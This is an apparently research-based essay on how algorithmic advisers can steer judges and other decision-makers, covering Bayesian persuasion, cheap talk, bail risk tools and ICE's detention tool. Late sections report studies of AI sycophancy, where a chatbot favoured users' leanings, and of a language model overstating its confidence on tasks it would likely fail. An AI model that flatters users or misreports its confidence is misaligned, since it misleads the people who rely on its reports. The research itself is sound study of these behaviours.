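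The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. He or she also knows that half of the people with a "guilty" result are innocent. But a 50% probability is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. (At exactly 50% the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor gets the benefit of the doubt. Aiming for 51% instead would cost the prosecutor only about one conviction in 100.)

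The judge makes the right decision in 70 of the 100 cases, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. A "guilty" result leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and an "innocent" result leads to the acquittal the judge would have chosen anyway. The investigation provides information, since it clears 40 people for certain, but the prosecutor has designed it so that the judge gains nothing from it.

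The 60% figure follows from the requirement that the judge's beliefs after the two results average out to the original 30%. The share of people in the "guilty" group times their probability of guilt therefore can't exceed 30%. To get the most convictions, the prosecutor lowers that probability to the judge's cut-off of 50%, which gives 30%/50% = 60%. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most 33%, while one who required only 40% would convict 75%. So the judge whose aims are closest to the prosecutor's gets the least informative investigation. In cheap talk, closer aims lead to more information, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under commitment they can lead to more or less.

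They also prove that no other form of communication, with or without commitment, could win the prosecutor more convictions. So a prosecutor can win at most 60% of cases before a judge who updates correctly, although a judge with fixed habits might be easier to steer.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend this to many yes-or-no facts at once. The receiver wants to guess each fact correctly, and the adviser wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the facts are independent, the receiver again gains nothing from an adviser who chooses the rule that best serves the adviser. If the facts are related, the receiver can gain, but by at most 50% over guessing without advice. The largest gain reported in the paper is about 26%, in an example with six facts.

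### What the designer gains by giving up freedom

In the first section's example of 100 defendants, a strict designer moved half of the "low" group into "high", and a judge who knew this released everyone. A designer who could commit to a published rule would move only about 8 people. "High" would then mean a risk of just over 50%, so the judge would jail 42 people instead of the 34 jailed with honest marks. The judge would be right about 70 of the 100 defendants, the same number as with no marks and 6 fewer than with honest marks.

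The rule doesn't have to involve chance. In the last section's court, with risks spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a judge with a 60% cut-off would not follow a designer who recommended detention for everyone above 10%. If the designer instead publishes a rule that recommends detention only above 20%, the average risk in that group is exactly 60%, and the judge detains all of them. That is 80% of defendants, compared with the 40% the judge would have detained with the full score.

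When someone with a 15% risk comes to court, this designer would like to recommend detention, but the published rule prevents it. Publishing the rule makes the steering work because the designer's influence over decisions in all other cases depends on that restraint.

An audit of calibration and agreement would find nothing wrong here. About 60% of the people in the "detain" group would miss court, so the recommendation is calibrated. The judge follows every recommendation, so agreement is 100%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer can replace any committed rule with plain recommendations that the judge always follows, without changing the decisions. To detect this kind of steering, an auditor has to ask what information the algorithm had but did not report. Publishing the points table isn't enough if the judge sees only the recommended action.

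The judge also has a possible defence, because he or she would do just as well on average by ignoring the prosecutor's investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a judge who could also commit to a rule in advance might threaten to choose the outcome the adviser likes least whenever any doubt remained. The adviser could then reveal everything in equilibrium. A single judge would struggle to make this threat believable, because he or she would want to act on strong evidence of guilt. A court system could do something similar by refusing to buy a tool whose scores are hidden.

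### How realistic is commitment?

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings where commitment is a reasonable approximation. The Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. Schools choose how coarse their grades will be before they know what their students will earn.

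Software fits this list fairly well, as long as the designer can't change the rule quietly or adjust individual cases. The judge also has to know what each message means, but a reliable figure for how many people marked "detain" would have missed court is enough, without reading the code. That figure is harder to get for bail than for a prosecutor's forensic test, because nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges could therefore still be guessing at it even if the county published its code in full.

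### Why sliding scales favour the truth

The last section's designer wanted decisions 0.05 lower than the judge did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and would have lost much less by committing to the truth than in cheap talk. With squared losses,

designer's expected loss = uncertainty left in the judge's mind + (size of the disagreement)².

The designer can't change the second term, because a judge who knows the rule always adds back the same 0.05. Only the first term depends on the rule, and reporting the truth reduces it to zero.

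This argument assumes that the designer and the judge want decisions to respond equally strongly to the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow relax this assumption in an example about a lobbyist and a politician, which works equally well for sentencing. Suppose the judge wants the sentence to match the seriousness of the case, while the legislature wants it to move by only a fraction α of any change in seriousness. If the judge learns everything, sentences vary too much for the legislature, and its loss from this is (1 − α)² times the variance in seriousness. If the judge learns nothing, sentences don't vary at all, and the loss from this is α² times the variance. The rest of the legislature's loss is the same in both cases, so it prefers full disclosure if α is above 1/2 and no disclosure if α is below 1/2. A legislature that wants every sentence to be longer by a fixed amount, such as two years,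 has an α of 1 and should tell the judge everything, however large that amount is.

Partial disclosure helps with yes-or-no decisions because the judge's decision doesn't respond to small changes in belief. The prosecutor can add innocent people to the "guilty" group without changing the judge's decision until the group's probability of guilt falls to 50%. When the decision is on a sliding scale, each weaker case added to a group immediately changes the decision for everyone in it.

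### When the judge knows something too

The prosecutor's rule is fragile because it leaves defendants in the "guilty" group with a 50% probability of guilt, so a little evidence of innocence is enough for an acquittal. Suppose the judge has a private signal about guilt that is right 70% of the time. With no investigation, the judge convicts 42% of defendants. To get convictions despite a private signal of innocence, the prosecutor has to raise the probability of guilt in the "guilty" group to 70%. That group can then include at most 30%/70%, or 43%, of defendants. Persuasion therefore adds less than one percentage point to the conviction rate, and the judge is right in 87% of cases. In this example, private information protects the judge almost completely and leads the prosecutor to provide a much better investigation.

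A designer who can take some decisions away from the judge has more options. Xu showed that handing a case to a judge with private information helps such a designer only if that information can move the estimated risk across the whole range where the designer and judge disagree.

Suppose the designer wants detention when the risk of a missed hearing is above 50%, and the judge wants it only above 60%, or odds of 1.5. The judge's private signal is again right 70% of the time, so it multiplies or divides the odds of a missed hearing by 7/3. If the algorithm's estimate is below about 39%, the judge releases the defendant whatever the signal, and if it is above about 78%, the judge detains whatever the signal. Between those figures, the judge follows the signal and is right 70% of the time.

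| Algorithm's estimate of the risk | Right if the designer decides | Right if the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 65% | 65% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

Handing the decision to the judge therefore helps the designer when the estimate is between about 39% and 70%, and hurts when it is between 70% and 78%. At an estimate of 75%, a good private signal lowers the risk to 56%. The judge then releases the defendant, although the designer would still prefer detention.

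A better-informed judge can make this worse. If the judge's signal is right 60% of the time, a good signal lowers the 75% estimate only to 67%, so the judge ignores it and detains everyone, which is right in 75% of cases. At 70% accuracy, the judge acts on the signal, and the share of right decisions falls to 70%. At 80% accuracy, a good signal lowers the risk to 43%, the designer agrees with the release, and the judge is right 80% of the time. The designer therefore loses when the signal is accurate enough to change the judge's decision but too inaccurate for the designer to agree with the change. Xu proves that a better-informed judge can't hurt a designer who is free to take the decision back.

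### Holding back on one side

The designer may also do better with an algorithm that reports less than it could. In the same example of 1,000 defendants, half of whom would miss court, the best available algorithm puts 375 in a "high" group with a 75% risk and 625 in a "low" group with a 35% risk. The judge releases everyone in the low group and ignores any bad private signals, including some the designer would have wanted the judge to act on.

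Now suppose the algorithm moves 72 randomly chosen people from "high" to "low". "High" still means 75%, but "low" now means 39%, just enough for the judge to detain people with a bad private signal. The designer still controls decisions in the high group, but decisions in the low group now depend on the judge's private signal.

| System | Right decisions out of 1,000, by the designer's standard |
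|---|---|
| Judge alone, no algorithm | 700 |
| Most accurate algorithm, no judge | 688 |
| Most accurate algorithm, judge always decides | 669 |
| Most accurate algorithm, designer chooses who decides | 688 |
| Algorithm that holds back on "low", designer chooses who decides | 715 |

This is Xu's "one-sided" information, in which the algorithm's high-risk reports are as informative as possible and its low-risk reports are vague by design. If the designer were more lenient than the judge, the pattern could reverse.

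The third row illustrates Xu's two policy results. One is that always leaving the decision to a human can be worse than deciding directly. The other is that giving people the most accurate algorithm can be worse than giving them none. In this example, the judge and the algorithm together do worse than either would alone, even though the judge makes no errors of reasoning. (Some laws require human oversight, which is a looser duty than leaving every decision to a human.)

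But the table uses the designer's weights, which treat a missed hearing as being as bad as a needless detention. A judge with a 60% cut-off considers a needless detention 1.5 times as bad. Without the algorithm, the judge causes 150 needless detentions and 150 missed hearings. With the most accurate algorithm, needless detentions fall by 122 to 28, and missed hearings rise to 303. Total errors rise by about 10%, but the judge's weighted loss falls by about 8%, from 375 to 345. A judge who updates correctly can never lose on average from a more accurate algorithm. Xu measures decision quality by the designer's payoff, so the claim that these policies "worsen decision quality" depends on accepting the designer's values.

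Xu suggests that misalignment may explain why risk tools have so often failed to improve decisions, citing the Dane County and Virginia studies. Virginia's judges do seem to have disagreed with the tool about young defendants, which fits this explanation. But the model shows only that misalignment is enough to cause disappointing results. In Dane County, the tool's recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions, which would also explain why showing them to the judge didn't help.

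### Limiting what a judge knows or what a judge may do

A legislature that can't control a judge's information can limit the judge's options instead, for example with minimum and maximum sentences. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) proves that limiting information and limiting discretion are, under general conditions, the same mathematical problem. In both, more freedom lets the judge make better use of the facts but gives the designer less control.

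A menu of alerts shows how limiting judges' discretion can be equivalent to limiting their information. Suppose a county offers alerts at risks of 20%, 40% and 60%, and each judge picks one and then detains or releases. The menu limits discretion because judges can choose only from those three alerts. The alerts also divide defendants into four risk groups, and a judge told only each defendant's group would make the same decisions as one who had picked the most useful alert.

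Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk turn one problem into the other by swapping the roles of facts and decisions. A cap on decisions corresponds to a report that gives exact values up to some point and puts everyone above it in one group. They use this correspondence to show when a regulator should simply cap a monopolist's prices.

Despite the equivalence, a given court can get different decisions depending on whether the designer limits the judge's information or the judge's choices. Suppose a judge wants the decision to equal the true state, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the judge learns only whether the state is above 1/3, he or she chooses 1/6 for the lower group and 2/3 for the higher one. If the judge instead sees the exact state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, he or she picks whichever is closer to the state, switching at 5/12. A case with a state of 0.4 therefore gets 2/3 under the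 first system and 1/6 under the second. To make the two problems equivalent, one has to change what the designer and the judge want as well as what the designer restricts.

The published version, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025), extends the result to rules that involve chance, as long as they are monotone. Roughly, a monotone rule can't group low-risk and high-risk people together while treating those in between differently. The result is mostly useful to theorists, who can use what is known about one kind of restriction to solve problems about the other.

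A shortlist is another way to limit discretion. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that narrows the options for people who are unsure of their own preferences. In the model, people sometimes do better with a misaligned algorithm than with an aligned one, because the misaligned one makes different mistakes from theirs.

### Measuring the response instead of assuming it

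These models require the designer to know the judge's cut-off and private information. Agarwal and colleagues replace both with a curve the designer can measure, *V*(*x*), which is the share of cases people get right after seeing the AI report probability *x*. They estimated the curve in a fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements.

The shape of the curve shows the designer what to do. Splitting a vague report into two more exact ones gives an average of two points on the curve. Where the curve bends upward, that average is higher than the point for the vague report, so the designer should report exact probabilities. Where it bends downward, vagueness may be better. And wherever the curve is below the AI's own accuracy, the AI should decide. (The prosecutor's best investigation comes from the same kind of graph, with the chance of a conviction in place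 of accuracy.)

The fact-checkers' curve bent upward, so there was no reason to withhold anything. When the AI reported 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were still right 62% of the time. Below about 33% and above about 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. Agarwal and colleagues then tested their predictions on new participants:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
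|---|---|---|
| People decide, no AI prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide, full prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide, one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without a prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with a prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The third row is the most relevant to courts that must leave every decision to a judge. Three levels worked as well as the full probability, and Agarwal and colleagues compare these levels to those in pretrial risk tools. A court may therefore lose very little by using coarse levels, if the designer chooses the boundaries to help people decide correctly.

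The method assumes that people respond only to the probability in the report, not to its wording or to the rule behind it. This was slightly wrong for people who got no prediction. They did better than expected, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. The curve is also specific to these participants, who were paid for accuracy and so shared the designer's aim. In Xu's example, the aims differ, which makes the curve jump at 39%, and this jump is why the designer gains from vagueness.

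The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy would leave a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people. But that policy would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

A designer who wants people to follow the AI can use the same method, with a curve that shows how often they follow it instead of how often they are right. Agarwal and colleagues find that the best report for this aim is a yes-or-no signal, whereas full disclosure is best for accuracy. In a bail court, the steering curve would be much easier to measure than the accuracy curve, because records show in every case whether the judge followed the advice.

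### Choosing which facts to show

An algorithm can also point the judge to a few facts in the file instead of giving a score or recommendation. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study this design for a reader who has time for only a limited number of facts. Every fact the algorithm shows is true, and the reader can check it.

The choice of which facts to show can also carry information. Suppose a file contains two yes-or-no facts and the algorithm may show only one. It shows the first if the two answers match and the second if they differ. A reader who knows this rule and sees that the first answer is "yes" can infer that the second is too, while a reader who takes the fact at face value learns nothing about the second. Guo and Spiess call these two kinds of reader sophisticated and naive, and prove that a rule designed for one kind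 can be arbitrarily bad for the other.

A published rule may not keep judges fully informed. The best rule for sophisticated readers can look like a secret code. Finding it is NP-hard even if the algorithm may show only one fact, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem. Rules for naive readers are much easier to compute if the number of facts is small. In a simple case with independent yes-or-no facts, the best rule for naive readers shows whatever is most surprising about the person.

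Guo and Spiess tried this approach in a simulation based on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Choosing up to ten facts for each home cut the naive reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also produced a smaller loss than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because the algorithm had the whole record and could leave out true facts that would have misled the reader.

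They assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, but acknowledge that a designer with different aims could deceive people by leaving out the most relevant facts. Suppose a defendant's risk is 30% before the judge learns anything specific, an earlier missed hearing doubles the odds, and a steady job halves them. For a man with both, the risk is still 30%. An algorithm whose printout highlights missed hearings and never mentions jobs would lead a naive judge to estimate 46%. The county could publish this rule, and every fact in the printout would be correct. A judge who knew the rule would realise that the printout would not mention a job even if the man had one, and could ask him.

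## Do people notice slanted advice and discount it?

A designer can fully control a judge's decisions only if the judge never questions the advice. In the cheap-talk model, information is lost because the judge knows how far the designer's aims differ from their own and corrects for it. Which model better fits a real court depends on how people respond to slanted advice, and they can do things other than accept it without question or fully correct for it.

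Suppose a tool reports a 40% risk for people whose true risk is 30%. A trusting judge acts on 40%, and a judge who knows the size of the slant acts on 30%. A vaguely suspicious judge may pull every score toward his or her own first guess, which discards some accurate information along with the slant. A busy judge may know about the slant but use the 40% anyway because working out a better number takes too long.

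### Hotel managers and an exaggerating algorithm

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023), which studied nine hotels over about 14 months, with almost six million observations of room prices. A company's algorithm recommended a price for each room and arrival date, and the hotel's manager decided whether to change the current one. The company and the manager both wanted the hotel to make money, but only the manager had to spend time changing prices. The recommendations changed about once a week, while managers changed a given price about once every 35 days.

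This gives the company a reason to exaggerate. If the best price has risen by 10% and the algorithm recommends a 12% rise, the manager is more likely to think the change is worth making. But a manager who copies the recommendation overshoots by two percentage points.

When managers changed a price, they chose the exact recommended price 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. When they entered their own price instead, it moved by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation.

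If those managers were only undoing an exaggeration, the algorithm must have been multiplying price changes by 1/0.72, or about 1.39. Garcia and colleagues think this is too high, because managers tend to set a price by hand when they know something that contradicts the recommendation. Using a model that accounts for this, they estimate that the algorithm exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.2 across all the hotels.

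The researchers had the recommendations but not the algorithm, so they could not observe the exaggeration directly. Their estimate also assumes that managers know the true exaggeration factor and correct for it, which is the question at issue here. A manager who moves only 72% of the way toward any advice would produce the same figure even if the recommendations were honest. Garcia and colleagues got similar results when they dropped the assumption that the company had chosen the exaggeration that served it best, but they still assumed that the managers' discount was correct.

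The copying doesn't depend on the model, and it may matter more for courts. In Garcia and colleagues' account, managers know that the recommendation is exaggerated and accept it because finding a better price isn't worth the effort. If that is right, noticing a slant does little to protect someone who is short of time.

The researchers measured the cost against the profit a hotel would lose by never changing its prices. Managers who had the recommendations avoided only 1 to 3% of that loss. An algorithm setting prices alone would have avoided 4 to 36%, even without the managers' private information. About 80% of the gain would come from making up for the managers' inattention by changing prices more often, and only about 10% from removing the exaggeration in the recommendations.

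Garcia and colleagues expect the same conflict wherever a person has an easy default, and they mention parole boards, which can leave someone in prison. A bail judge with a few minutes per file may also be tempted to accept a slanted score. But the judge in Dane County rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, so judges may copy recommendations much less than hotel managers do. The managers also shared the company's aim, and the algorithm exaggerated both price rises and price cuts. The hotel study therefore gives little evidence about a designer who wants more detention than the judge does.

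### Honesty and trust in the laboratory

In laboratory tests of cheap talk, one player advises another, and both know how far their interests differ. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that players' average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium, but messages were more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than in that equilibrium.

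Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants in a game with five possible states and a simpler one with three. Across these experiments, messages become less informative as the players' interests diverge, as the theory predicts. But advisers rarely report intervals and instead tend to give an exaggerated number, much like the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested.

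The extra trust isn't necessarily a mistake, because a receiver should rely more on advisers who are more truthful than the theory predicts. Whether courts can expect the same truthfulness depends on why those advisers are truthful.

One explanation is that people go only a few steps into the chain of corrections. An adviser exaggerates a little, assuming the receiver is trusting, the receiver allows for a little exaggeration, and neither thinks much further. In Xu and Dean's example, the report for the same defendant fell from 0.50 to 0.11 over six steps. People who stop after two or three would still send fairly honest reports.

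Another explanation is that people dislike lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Given what senders expected of receivers, the vast majority of truthful messages about private information were also the ones that would have paid the senders best. This makes the laboratory results less reassuring for courts, because a designer who has learned a judge's habits from past decisions will have better-founded expectations and may find that truthful advice no longer best serves their aims.

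Advisers may also become less honest over time. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two competing advisers sent messages to a receiver who didn't know exactly what either of them wanted. Both consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on, until communication began to break down. A court usually has only one risk tool, but a judge can be similarly unsure about the aims behind its advice.

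### Can people learn to correct a slant?

In the 2022 experiment where Vodrahalli and colleagues improved people's answers by overstating an AI's confidence, participants judged, for example, which period a painting came from or whether an online comment was sarcastic. They answered first, then saw the advice as a mark on a confidence scale and could revise. With honest advice, they didn't move in about half of cases. The slant never changed which answer the advice favoured. (The "AI" was really an average of earlier participants' answers.)

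Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time but never learned whether a particular answer was right, so they had no way to discover the slant. Overconfidence can also do harm in these conditions. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reports that people are more likely to follow an AI's wrong advice when the AI is overconfident than when its confidence is accurate.

Feedback changes this quickly. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its stated confidence, then guessed whether the answer was right. The puzzle had no visible answer, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI, all of which were right half the time. After every guess, participants found out whether the AI had been right.

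| AI's stated confidence | Correct guesses, trials 1–10 | Correct guesses, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Within 50 trials, they did as well as people whose AI was not overconfident. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of that group never really did. People seem able to mentally shift or stretch a confidence scale, but many can't reverse it.

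This suggests that the benefit Vodrahalli and colleagues found might fade if people could check the advice, although neither experiment tested that. Li and Steyvers also made learning easy, because someone who read the confidence scores perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. No risk score separates defendants nearly that well.

People may also discount a slant they already know about from elsewhere. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a range of economic decisions, then let them discuss some of those decisions with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The effect was smaller when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree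 with and flatter its user.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users allow for the usual amount of sycophancy but still react to any extra. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together in their views than others did. But users who discounted nothing could also have moved closer together by learning from the opposing arguments, so the evidence for discounting is indirect. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right, a judge who had adjusted to a tool's usual slant could still be swayed by an increase in it.

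### Wisconsin's warning

A court could simply warn judges that the advice may be wrong. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but only with a written warning in the pre-sentence report. The warning has to explain that

- the company treats the weights as a trade secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
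- some studies suggest the tool may rate minority defendants as high-risk disproportionately often
- nobody has checked it on a Wisconsin population
- its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

The court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must justify a sentence on grounds other than the score. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

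To correct for a slant, a judge has to know its direction and size. Only the point about minority defendants suggests a direction, and none gives a size.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021; summarised in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*) tested warnings about the limits of machine advice on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their bail decisions. People also did not get better at identifying who would reoffend. Plainer wording made no real difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

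One possible reason is that many estimates moved without crossing the person's cut-off for detention.

When the researchers added feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphical warnings, people followed the advice less. But they mostly rejected it in the wrong cases, following it less when it was closer to the truth. A general warning can make people distrust a tool without helping them correct for its errors. Virginia's judges may have come to distrust their scores without any warning, since they seem to have used them less over time. A judge who ignores a tool avoids its slant but also loses any information it provides.

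Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which reports three experiments with an invented medical diagnosis. Participants classified images of tissue samples with help from an AI whose mistakes all went the same way. Those who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. But people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

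The difference between the two studies may come from how well people could check the advice. The tissue samples had clear classification rules and a suspicious participant could look at the image again, whereas someone who doubts a reoffending score has nothing comparable to look at.

### What each side learns over time

A designer and a judge who work together for years can learn about each other, but this is easier for the designer, who sees the judge's decision in every case. In the model of Pan and colleagues, those decisions are enough for the designer to learn how strongly the judge discounts advice.

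A discount still limits what the designer can do with that knowledge. If the judge in their example, who starts at 25% and detains at 60%, took the evidence at full strength, the designer could get at most 25/60, or 42%, of defendants detained. If the judge moves only 70% of the way to the belief the evidence supports, the maximum falls to 25/75, or 33%, and at half of the way it falls to 25/95, or 26%. This limit applies even if the judge suspects nothing. But Pan and colleagues assume that the discount never changes, so their model can't show what happens if the judge grows warier, or more trusting, with experience.

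A judge has to learn from outcomes whether a tool's scores are slanted. Suppose the tool reports a 40% risk when the true risk is 30%. If the judge releases everyone with that score, it takes about 84 outcomes before the gap is twice its standard error. If the judge releases only one in five, getting that many outcomes takes about 420 defendants with that score. Even then, the judge might reasonably think the released group did well because he or she had picked the safest people.

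When advice is slanted towards detention, much of the evidence that would reveal the slant is therefore missing. A slant towards release is easier to discover, because the people the judge releases will miss more hearings than the tool predicted. But a judge may not see the records of missed hearings unless someone compiles them.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, examine whether concern for its reputation would keep an adviser honest. In their model, an AI reports high or low confidence in a task and earns a fee if the user then hands it over. The user sees how well the AI does only if she hands over the task. They prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the AI could claim high confidence on tasks it expected to fail without hurting its reputation.

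Reputation restrains the AI only when it gives enough weight to future fees and its reputation is easily damaged. If the user trusts it enough to overlook a failure, its best strategy is to claim high confidence every time. A tool that judges respect can therefore exaggerate its confidence more freely than one they already doubt.

The researchers then put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68% of the possible gains from handing over tasks. A user who knew exactly how the model reported would recover only 29% of that loss, because the rest came from information that the reports no longer contained. (The users were formulas, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people would notice.)

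In this game, the user learns about the adviser by following a confident report. A judge likewise learns about a tool by following its recommendation to release a defendant, but learns almost nothing about it by following a recommendation to detain. Reputation is therefore probably a weaker check on a tool that is too harsh than on one that is too lenient.

No study appears to have tested deliberately slanted advice on sitting judges. The participants in these experiments were mostly lay people. The hotel managers were professionals, but it is unclear whether their adviser exaggerated. Slanting the advice in live cases would put defendants at risk, but researchers could give judges slanted scores for closed cases, with and without feedback, and measure how long they took to correct for the slant.

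## When does advice become the decision in public agencies?

In June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its risk tool so that it could no longer recommend releasing anyone. The change came close to slanting a tool's advice in live cases, which researchers can't ethically do. ICE's staff still made the final decisions, as judges do, but they were employees whose supervisors could overrule them.

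### How ICE's tool lost its lenient recommendations

For many of the people it arrests for deportation, ICE can legally choose between detention, release on bond and release without bond while their cases continue. In 2012, ICE began using a Risk Classification Assessment, which rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high. For each of the nine pairs of levels, a grid gives either a recommendation or a referral to a supervisor without one. The Obama administration introduced the tool to limit detention to people who posed a risk.

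Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, used freedom of information requests to obtain the tool's rules and about 455,000 decisions. They counted nineteen changes to the tool between 2012 and 2016, with two large ones in January 2014 and February 2015:

| | July 2012 to December 2013 | January 2014 to January 2015 | February 2015 to October 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs leading to "release" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
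| Pairs leading to "detain, with bond" | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Pairs leading to "detain, without bond" | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Pairs referred to a supervisor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| People ICE released | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| People ICE offered bond | 16% | 14% | 3% |
| People ICE detained without bond | 73% | 78% | 92% |

(The last three rows include people whom the law required ICE to detain whatever their risk, so they don't measure discretion alone.)

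ICE also changed the scores behind the grid. From February 2015, entering the country without authorization after January 2014 added 14 points to the flight-risk score, and 9 points were enough for a "high" rating. A settled address, close family, a citizen spouse or child, military service and property could together take off only 5 points, which left 9. Having a lawyer no longer counted. With the PSA, value judgments like this are in the local grid, but ICE had put a policy about recent arrivals in the risk score itself.

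ICE then removed "release" from the tool's recommendations in June 2017. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, which relays a 2018 Reuters investigation, quotes the government's explanation that the change aligned the tool with President Trump's order to end "catch and release". An ICE spokesman told reporters that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, but the rules that Koulish and Evans obtained show that bond recommendations had ended in 2015. The tool did not recommend detention for everyone, since it could still refer a case to a supervisor.

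### What happened to low-risk people in New York

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, two detained men sued ICE's New York office on behalf of everyone it was holding without bond. They argued that the office had secretly adopted a "no-release policy", although the law required it to consider each person individually. Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the federal judge's ruling in the case, sets out the figures for people whom the tool itself rated low on both flight risk and danger:

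| ICE's decision, New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detention without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| All low-risk people | 874 | 322 |

The complaint put the later rate of release or bond at around 2%, but these counts give 3.7%. Either way it had been 47%.

ICE denied having any such policy. A deputy director of the New York office said that staff considered every case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved someone with a conviction or pending charges. Hellerstein answered that ICE had not shown any sudden change in the people it arrested around 2017, so their records couldn't explain a sudden change in its decisions. ICE also pointed out that staff had begun to depart more often from the tool's recommendations, but that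 didn't explain the collapse in releases either.

He ordered the office not to apply stricter standards for release than it had used before 6 June 2017. The order covers ICE's decisions but not the software.

### How much of this was the tool?

The New York figures alone aren't enough to answer this. Across all risk levels, the office released or offered bond to about 40% of people in 2013 and 2014. The average from January 2013 to early June 2017 was 29%, so the rate must have fallen well before the tool lost its "release" recommendation. New enforcement orders had also taken effect earlier in 2017.

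*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) gives stronger evidence by comparing decisions nationwide just before and just after 5 June 2017. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. A gradual change in who ICE arrests, or in how staff feel about detention, shouldn't produce a sudden drop on one day. David Hausman had earlier analysed the New York data for the plaintiffs.

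If the change to the tool also halved the rate in New York, the rate there would have fallen from 29% to about 15%. Instead, it fell below 2%. This calculation is crude, since the local effect could have been larger, but it suggests that the tool was only part of the explanation there. The complaint also alleged that the New York office adopted its own blanket policy around the time headquarters changed the software.

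Even the national estimate reflects more than the removal of the "release" recommendation. On the same day, ICE changed how the tool scored flight risk and cut its referrals to supervisors by two thirds. Hausman can't separate the effects of the new scores and the new recommendations. After these changes, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

In the cheap-talk model, a decision-maker ignores a recommendation that never varies because it carries no information. ICE's staff did not ignore theirs, and one reason may be that the recommendation also determined which decisions someone would have to defend. An officer who wanted to release a person had to depart from the system's recommendation to detain, and Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who did so.

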